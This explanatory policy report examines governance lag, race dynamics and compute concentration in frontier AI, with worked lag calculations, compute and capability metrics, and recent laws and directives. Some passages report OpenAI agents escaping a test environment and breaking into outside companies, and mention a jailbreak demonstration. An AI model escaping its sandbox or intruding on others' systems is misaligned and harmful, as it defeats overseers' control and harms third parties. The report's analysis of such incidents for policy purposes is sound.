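# Governance Lag, Race Dynamics and Compute Concentration in Frontier AI: What the Evidence Shows

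## What the three patterns are and how they are measured

Frontier AI means the AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Frontier developers are the few companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training one model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and people who know how to use them. Governments have begun to regulate the developers and test their models.

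Three claims recur in arguments about how well frontier AI development is going: oversight arrives late (governance lag), competition pushes developers to take more risk (race dynamics), and computing power and talent are gathering in few hands (concentration). Stated this loosely, the claims are always true, because every law comes later than something, any two companies in the same business compete, and some company is always the biggest. To be worth testing, each claim needs a definition under which it could turn out false.

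Governance lag is the time between a change in AI capability or use and a working institutional response to it. Measuring it requires dates for both the change and the response. There is no lag if a rule or testing regime already covers the change when it occurs. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses the term "governance latency" for the delay between "the emergence of structural misalignments" and the ability of institutions to respond effectively, and leaves its measurement to future research. The delay would be hard to measure under this definition because it is unclear how to date the emergence of a structural misalignment.

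Race dynamics are the choices rivals make about speed and caution when each one's best choice depends on how far along the others are. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer needs eight more weeks to test a model. Taking that time would lose it some revenue if its nearest rival were a year behind, and first place as well if the rival were three weeks behind. The developer is racing if it cuts the testing to two weeks because the rival is close, but not if it would test for eight weeks either way. A close contest is therefore not enough to establish a race. Neither is haste, since a company may hurry because customers are waiting or money is running out. The definition also leaves open whether racing increases risk, because a developer might respond to a close rival by testing more if a public failure would send its customers to that rival.

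Concentration is the share of some total, such as chips, researchers or revenue, that the largest few holders have. The claim that compute (the processing capacity used to develop, train and run AI models) is becoming more concentrated is false if the largest holders' shares stay level or fall, even if each holder's stock of chips multiplies.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Concern about late oversight long predates frontier AI. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, described technologies that develop ever faster while legislatures stall, regulations become rigid and courts move slowly. Scholars call this the pacing problem. According to Marchant, it leaves some problems under rules that no longer fit them and others without any meaningful oversight. Measures of governance lag therefore cannot assume that there is no lag wherever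 a rule exists.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, businesses and users have adapted to the technology and have an interest in keeping it as it is.

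People often conflate slow institutions with the Collingridge dilemma, but the two call for different remedies. Faster institutions would solve the problem if slowness were all of it. But if Collingridge is right, a government that acts faster also acts on less knowledge, so a short lag can mean a bad rule. Collingridge still thought control was possible and listed ways to preserve it, though Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his argument. One way is to keep several technical options open, which is easier in a system of many small units than in one with a few very large units that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure.

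The history of regulation also does not support the strictest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often came late and then caught up. Car makers, for example, put millions of polluting cars on the road before regulators made them cut emissions. Regulators did best where a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, and where operators could build precaution into equipment and routine, as in civil aviation. They had more trouble with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and with capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined. The article adds that catching up counts as success only if nothing collapses irreversibly in the meantime. How much a lag matters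 therefore depends on the harm as well as on the lag's length.

### Dividing the lag

Measuring governance lag in parts shows where the delay occurred, which a single figure would hide. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper about robots and other machines that combine AI with a body, divides the lag into three parts. Observational lag is the time until a technology's deployment and effects become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time before support reaches the workers and regions that lose out.

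The first two lags apply to frontier developers with little change, as time to notice and time to act. Distributive lag fits less well, because the question there is usually whether a developer does anything differently, so the remaining lag is better defined as the time from the formal act until it has an effect. Suppose a model acquires a dangerous ability in January. Officials learn of it in July, a legislature passes a law eighteen months later, and the law's duties start to bind a year after that. The lag is 6 + 18 + 12 = 36 months, and better information for officials could have removed at most six of them. The total also depends on the starting date chosen. If the developer had used the model internally for four months before release, a count that begins at release misses those months.

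Measuring the lag also requires an end point, which Liu sets at a substantive response. A response is substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, starts a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. This rule is useful, but opening a review ends only the time to act, and the review may change nothing. Liu also warns that authorities may respond quickly to everything they can see and still lag badly if they see only a small part of what is happening.

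### Units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers size a training run by its total number of FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, set out two ways to work out that total. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

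A hypothetical training run on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, would use about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP if it ran for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of peak. The percentage of peak achieved usually lies between 20 and 60, so an outsider who knew everything else about the run could only place the total between 1.7 and 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other way starts from the model:

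training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) active at each step, and D is the number of training tokens (fragments of text). The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6 per cent. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods agree to within a factor of two even when researchers have to guess some inputs, and they stress that both give approximations.

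FLOP measure work done, whereas a stock of chips is measured by its speed. Chips differ in speed, so a plain count of them means little. The H100-equivalent (H100e) instead expresses a stock as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same speed. Epoch AI, a research group whose data many later figures depend on, calculates this in its *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion uses chips' specifications, and real performance can differ. Growth figures also depend on what is measured. In November 2026, Epoch AI put one year's growth at 4.6-fold for the capacity to run AI agents and 2.6-fold for compute capacity. Totals depend on which chips are counted, too. The sales figures track delivered chips, some of which may not yet be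 running in a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, since a company can rent.

For capability the common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A benchmark is a standard set of test problems, and no single one will do for long, because strong models all end up near full marks. The ECI borrows a technique from educational testing, where pupils sit different exams and examiners still want to compare them. Epoch AI fits this equation to all the scores at once:

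expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (not the D of the training formula), and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near D. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. Two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4, but one has a slope of 0.08 and the other 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score about 59 per cent on the first and 72 per cent on the second.

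The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives other models a 90 per cent interval relative to those two. The scores are meaningful as comparisons between models, which researchers often convert into time. A ten-week capability lead means that a rival took ten weeks to match a score. Epoch AI acknowledges that scores can shift when new results come in, and that developers may publish only their best results or tune models to the tests. Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards help with selective publication but do much less about tuning. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* raises a deeper objection. It replaces the single scale with four skills, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models. If ability has several dimensions, two developers can have the same index score while each is well ahead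 in a different skill.

Concentration has two standard measures. The concentration ratio adds up the shares of the largest few holders. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) squares every holder's percentage share and adds the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares. It ranges from near zero to 10,000 for a single holder. Three hypothetical firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent have an HHI of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800 and a two-firm concentration ratio of 80 per cent. Shares of 60, 20 and 20 per cent give the same ratio but an HHI of 4,400, because squaring gives extra weight to the biggest firm. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page classifies markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a threshold that three equal firms exceed with a score of 3,333.

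Officials wrote that threshold for mergers, where they first define a market and then, as ProMarket (2024) explains, usually measure each firm's share of its revenue. A stock of chips is not a market in that sense, so 1,800 is only a rough guide for chip ownership. Missing detail can also change the HHI. If the 20 per cent in the example were an "other" category, the HHI would be 3,800 if that category were one owner and barely above 3,400 if it were many tiny owners. Epoch AI's chip data has this problem because it lacks a full breakdown of the "other" owners.

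### Kinds of evidence

Companies know their own numbers best, and they choose which to publish. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest customers, but it has changed the category it reports. For several quarters it gave a figure for "large cloud service providers", and for the quarter ending in January 2026 it gave one for "hyperscalers", the largest owners of cloud data centres. Epoch AI takes "hyperscalers" to include Meta and the earlier term to exclude it. On that reading, the two figures, both near 50 per cent, describe different groups. Stated plans are even weaker evidence. Meta announced in January 2024 how many Nvidia chips it meant to buy that year but did not later confirm whether it had bought them.

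Outside estimates fill the gaps, and the better ones include a range. In Epoch AI's sales data, the upper bound of most 90 per cent intervals is about twice the lower bound. But a range reflects only the uncertainties included in the calculation, and Epoch AI's ownership estimates do not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China. Epoch AI also adjusts its figures for Nvidia's customers to match Nvidia's statements, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

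Legal records give exact dates for a rule's proposal, adoption and entry into force, and for when each duty starts to apply. An analyst can therefore make the lag look shorter by counting to adoption, or longer by counting to the day the last duty applies. The dates don't show whether anyone complied. Leaks to journalists can reveal information that no company would publish, but the leaker chooses what to share, and an accurate report can become outdated. For example, in January 2025 the press reported that four companies had each ordered $10 billion or more of Nvidia's newest equipment, but at least some of those orders were later delayed or cancelled.

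Expert surveys are good evidence of what experts believe but much weaker evidence about the patterns themselves, particularly if the people who respond are those already worried about them. In laboratory experiments, researchers can change one condition, such as how close a rival is, and observe how players respond. These experiments show cause and effect within the laboratory, usually with small prizes and participants who have never run a company. Formal models are further removed from the data. They show what rational rivals would do under certain assumptions, and changing the assumption about who bears the losses from an accident can reverse the result.

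### Pattern and cause

Most of these sources can document a pattern, but few can show its cause. Suppose two developers release models in the same week and both cut their testing short. Rivalry would explain this, but so would a new generation of chips that reached both in the same month, or a large customer's deadline. To attribute the shortened testing to rivalry, a researcher needs further evidence, such as a comparison with the same developer's conduct when its nearest rival was far behind, or internal messages in which managers give the rival's launch date as their reason.

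Measures of concentration also don't identify its cause. A rising HHI for chip ownership might reflect the lower costs of very large data centres, the cash a few companies already had, or long-term contracts that lock up supply. A government would want to know which before trying to change it. Similarly, a three-year gap between a capability and a law may come from a slow legislature, successful lobbying, or a decision to wait until officials knew more, which is at least defensible given Collingridge's dilemma. The dates would be the same in each case, so only a record of how the decision came about could identify the cause.

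## How long laws take to reach frontier developers

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that bind frontier developers. The White House has a signed agreement with six AI companies that creates no legal duties. The table gives four dates for each, because a law's duties can begin after it is enacted, and penalties for breaching them can begin later still. The table also includes SB 1047, a California bill that failed.

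| Measure | Proposed | Enacted | Obligations apply | Penalties possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 (in force 1 August 2024) | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: listed high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 2 August 2028 |
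| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | Never |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | No bill | Signed 29 September 2026 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 (voluntary) | Never |

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft covered uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie products like ChatGPT. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act" in 2023. The 2021 date in the table is correct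 for the bill but misleading for the general-purpose rules, which matter most here. Counted from 2023, those rules took roughly two years to become duties.

Those duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In the year between, it could not fine developers for ignoring their duties. It can now fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

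The high-risk rules cover AI used in areas such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, or built into products such as toys and medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance were late. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council agreed on 29 June. The resulting regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July and moves the deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it took effect on 27 July, which was six days before the first of the old deadlines.

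The EU took 39 months to bring the AI Act into force and eight months to postpone part of it. Moving a date is easier than writing a law, but the comparison suggests that EU procedure can be fairly quick when a deadline is close. Lawmakers also choose how long to wait before a rule applies. The Omnibus's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026, about four months after the regulation took effect.

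The postponement has a limited effect on frontier developers because the high-risk duties fall mainly on companies that sell AI for a particular use, and the Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

### California and New York

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have put duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, and it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely (a "kill switch"). Industry opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto.

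SB 53 took twelve months from introduction to binding duties. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047 gives 23 months, which is the better measure of how long California needed to get a frontier AI law. SB 53 is lighter than SB 1047, though. It requires developers to publish a safety framework (their policy on testing for severe risks and responding to any they find) and to report serious incidents, but it drops the kill switch requirement. Legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 and, as CSIS recounts, removed it before the final text.

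New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. By then it too had lost its requirement for outside evaluation. Its duties start on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone.

CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals have failed, while those close to existing industry practice have become law. A legislature can shorten its lag by requiring less of developers, and an analysis of dates alone would miss this.

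### One lag worked in full

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The interval is 1,341 days, or about 44 months. It divides like this:

20 months until the AI Act was in force + 12 months until the duties applied + 12 months until the AI Office could enforce them = 44 months

EU lawmakers took almost no time to notice ChatGPT, since it was public from its first day and they were already considering a bill. More than half of the 44-month lag came after the Act entered into force, from waiting periods written into it. Faster negotiations could have removed at most 20 months.

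Months are an awkward unit for a technology that changes quickly, so it is tempting to restate the lag as an amount of AI progress. The usual yardstick is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives software tasks to skilled people and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon has even odds on a task that takes a person five hours. The conversion is then simple:

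number of doublings = lag ÷ doubling time

growth in task length = 2^(number of doublings)

The answer depends on which doubling time we use. In METR's first dataset, from March 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). METR's January 2026 revision gives a doubling time of 131 days for 2023 onwards. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises press coverage of METR's November update, gives four months.

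| Doubling time | Doublings in 44 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.3 | about 80-fold |
| 131 days | 10.2 | about 1,200-fold |
| 4 months | 11.0 | about 2,000-fold |

The doubling time of 131 days fits this lag best because it covers nearly the same period. At that rate, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled about ten times between ChatGPT's release and the first day on which the EU could fine a developer. This estimate assumes that the trend held for the last six months of the lag, which fall after the January revision. According to Newsroom America, the November update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

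### What the conversion can and cannot show

At 131 days per doubling, a twelve-month phase-in spans 2.8 doublings, enough for task length to grow about sevenfold. At the older seven-month rate, a phase-in of the same length between 2019 and 2025 would have spanned 1.7 doublings, a little over a threefold increase.

Small errors in the doubling time become large errors in the multiple. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant. This is reassuring about the trend, but a doubling time 10 per cent longer would reduce the 1,200-fold increase to about 630-fold, and one 10 per cent shorter would raise it to about 2,650-fold. "About ten doublings" is therefore a much safer statement than "1,200 times". The reanalysis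 also did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time itself.

Time-horizon estimates for individual models are even less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about twelve times the bottom, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or about sixteen months of progress at the recent rate. The uncertainty is partly due to a shortage of very long tasks, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other 26 had estimated times. METR also wrote that capabilities "are getting harder to measure" in the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

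Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to re-estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes a person. Difficulty barely rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

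Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. If the frontier horizon had doubled every 131 days up to then, the best models of late 2022 would have had a horizon of about one minute. The frontier would then have crossed the whole flat stretch during the 44-month lag, and that stretch accounts for nearly four of the lag's ten doublings.

The measure also covers a narrow range of tasks, mostly software problems that a computer can check. METR's November update added work that calls for judgment, and models did worse at it. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Ten doublings in task length therefore don't show that general ability, let alone risk, has doubled ten times.

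A more basic limit, which better data would not fix, is that dividing the lag by a doubling time only restates the lag in different units. Whether ten doublings make a rule obsolete depends on the rule. A duty to report serious incidents works much the same for a model with a one-minute horizon as for one with a ten-hour horizon, but a list of dangerous abilities that developers must test for could go out of date in a single doubling.

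### Choosing the starting event

The 44-month figure also assumes that ChatGPT was the change that called for a response. Other starting points are just as defensible and give very different lags to the same end date, 2 August 2026.

| Starting event | Date | Lag | Doublings at 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI opens GPT-3 to outside developers | 11 June 2020 | 74 months | Rate not measured for this period |
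| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 44 months | 10.2 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 41 months | 9.4 |
| Anthropic reveals Claude Mythos | 7 April 2026 | 4 months | 0.9 |
| OpenAI discloses break-ins by its agents | 21 July 2026 | 12 days | 0.1 |

GPT-3 is a reasonable starting point for measuring the lag if the concern is general-purpose models, since businesses could build on one from 2020. The public noticed these models when ChatGPT came out, but its underlying model was not much more capable than what OpenAI already had. Starting from ChatGPT therefore measures the response to a surge in use more than to a new capability.

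Someone who worries about AI systems that can attack computers might measure the delay from the two events in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the dates of both. In April, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, then unreleased, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. The EU's powers began twelve days after the July disclosure, though whether they cover a developer's internal tests is disputed. Measured from July, the law was almost on time, but only by coincidence, because the EU had fixed the date two years earlier.

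The length of the lag also depends on the end point. The EU's duties began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and California's after 37 months. "Regulation came 44 months late" is therefore a claim about one product and one kind of legal power, and quoting it accurately requires naming both.

### When governments moved fast

The US government's response to Claude Mythos is the clearest evidence that governments can respond quickly. The Trump administration had spent its first year trying to remove AI rules, including state rules. But within weeks of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said officials were studying an executive order to put future models with serious security implications through a process before release.

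The order came on 2 June, 56 days after the announcement, and was weaker than Hassett's remarks had suggested. It lets companies choose whether to give the government access to their models before release. CSIS reports that in the same period the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed evaluation agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Center already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

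Anthropic received a binding government directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, ten days after the order. It required the company to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The models had been available for three days, according to Asia Times. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, and it did so the same day.

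The legal basis was export control, the law limiting what companies may sell or send abroad. The directive cited "national security authorities", but Anthropic's statement names no statute, and the company complained that the letter gave no specific details about the security concern. US export rules have long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's foreign staff. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

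The government could act in days because it used a power it already had, so nobody had to draft a bill, negotiate its text or wait for a phase-in period to end. The previous section counts a response once it changes an enforceable obligation. By that test, the lag from the models' release was three days.

It is much less clear whether the decision was a good one. Anthropic understood it to be a response to a reported jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the demonstration turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. This account comes from a firm that had just lost two products, and the government may have had information it did not share. Still, the case shows the problem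 Collingridge described, that officials who act early act on less knowledge. Hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's figure, seem to have lost access to a model because of a single reported jailbreak.

### Binding law and voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments usually come sooner than laws. In May 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks and assess severe risks. Sixteen months later, California enacted a statute that largely copied these commitments, which may be part of why it passed.

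The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) also looks quick. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

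The September text set no deadlines. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. It agreed dates with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting by then, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

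The Accord's first deadline comes 93 days after signature, while the AI Act's general-purpose rules became enforceable two years after entering into force. But the Accord's deadlines are mostly for setting things up. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every date in the Accord before any auditor had reported a finding.

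A company that fails to meet the Accord's terms faces no penalty. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. Maximum penalties under the binding laws vary widely. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum of 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion, while a $1 million penalty would equal about ten minutes of revenue.

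Although the Accord is voluntary, it goes further than SB 53 and the RAISE Act on auditing. It calls for an external auditor, whereas the two state laws only require developers to disclose whether they used one. State law may catch up in Illinois, where, according to CSIS, the recently approved SB 315 makes outside evaluation compulsory.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company has kept to a voluntary arrangement if its terms are secret. The framework behind the June executive order was still confidential on 9 September, when ARI (2026), an advocacy group, sent the president a coalition letter asking for its release.

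The export directive took effect as quickly as a voluntary pledge and had more immediate force than any of the statutes, but it gave developers no published standard to meet in advance. Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". By August 2026, Congress had at least one proposal for federal oversight, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

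## Why governments respond late

More than half of the 44 months between ChatGPT's release and enforceable EU rules were waiting periods that lawmakers chose, so slow procedure explains at most part of the delay. Other possible causes are thin staffing, poor information, rules based on measures that go out of date, missing technical standards, and lobbying. These causes need different remedies. Hiring more inspectors, for example, does not stop a legislature from delaying on purpose.

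### Staff and money

The EU AI Office employs more than 140 people, but only a little over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Two days before its enforcement powers began, the office was adding 38 people, McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. In late September, the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The recruits may not have arrived or may have gone to other units, or the 38 may be mostly the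 same people as the 36 Stan counted.

The UK AI Security Institute has over 150 staff, according to an opinion piece in European Business Review. The piece puts this at five times the EU's capacity, though the ratio is closer to four if the EU unit has 40 staff. Procedure partly explains the gap. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the institute's founders freed it from much of the usual civil service bureaucracy, and that at least two AI Office staff moved there in 2025. For the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), output is a better guide to capacity than headcount. The agency reported more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to the newsletter AI Central.

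Regulators' budgets are much smaller than a frontier developer's. Transformer's 2025 figures are €46.5 million ($55 million) for the AI Office and a starting fund of £100 million ($135 million) for the UK institute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites a forecast that OpenAI will burn $45 billion in cash, about 800 times the AI Office's figure and 330 times the UK institute's. The figures cover different periods, and cash burn excludes spending that OpenAI covers from revenue. The ratio also exaggerates the regulators' disadvantage, because they need only to test frontier models, not train them. A fairer comparison would be with OpenAI's spending on safety testing.

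Thin staffing didn't stop the AI Office from starting quickly, but it limits how much the office can check afterwards. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), AI Founders expects enforcement to follow complaints rather than systematic inspection. The report also describes an open letter in which eight think tanks asked the Commission to raise the number of enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030.

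National governments are further behind. The AI Act required each member state to name a single contact point for market surveillance by 2 August 2025. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The delay affects the high-risk rules more than frontier developers, whom the AI Office supervises directly. Naming a contact point costs little, so the missed deadlines seem to reflect low priority more than lack of money.

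### Developers know first

When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the EU learned of it from a company blog post. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained about this, according to 高, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Until August, the office could ask developers for information but not compel them to answer. Even now, the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, Uuk notes, so it might still not cover a similar incident.

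Anthropic admits the imbalance in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, writing that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". To help, the company published three measures: how much AI research its own models perform, how well it oversees AI agents, and how it divides its compute. These are useful, but Anthropic chose them and can stop publishing them.

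AI companies withhold data on their training progress mainly to keep it from rivals. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently published internal data on the company's progress, he acknowledged that it gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Fear of competitors doesn't explain why governments went so long without demanding such data in confidence, which would avoid most of the competitive harm.

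A government that learns of a risk late may find that the easiest ways to control it are no longer available. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that a company's restraint works only until open-weight models (models that anyone may download and run) catch up. While only a few companies have a dangerous capability, a government can control it by dealing with them. Once an equally capable open-weight model is released, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. CEPS notes that AI agents' success rate on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rose from 5 to 96 per cent in about two years. If a government had only that long to act, it could easily miss its chance by waiting for real attacks.

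That makes waiting harmful, but it doesn't show that governments waited because they lacked evidence. ChatGPT was public from its first day, and the EU still took years to respond. Poor information is a much better explanation for slow responses to events inside companies, such as the July break-in. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints, which should give a small office some sources other than company blogs.

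### Thresholds that age

A law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers, preferably before anyone releases them. Lawmakers settled on training compute, which developers can calculate in advance and which predicted capability fairly well for years. A compute threshold also limits the burden to companies that can afford very large training runs.

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Its developer must evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities warrant it. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same figure.

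The hypothetical 10,000-chip training run in the first section would pass the EU threshold after 29 days and the American one after about 290. If better methods let the developer train an equally capable model in a fifth of the time, a 290-day run would take 58 days and fall well below the American threshold.

In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reported that developers were getting better results from "reasoning" models, which do more computing when they answer a question, and less from enlarging the first stage of training. Caputo expected the compute thresholds to miss these gains unless regulators read the phrase "cumulative compute used for training" very broadly. The Act requires the Commission to keep its criteria up to date, but the threshold can still become outdated between revisions.

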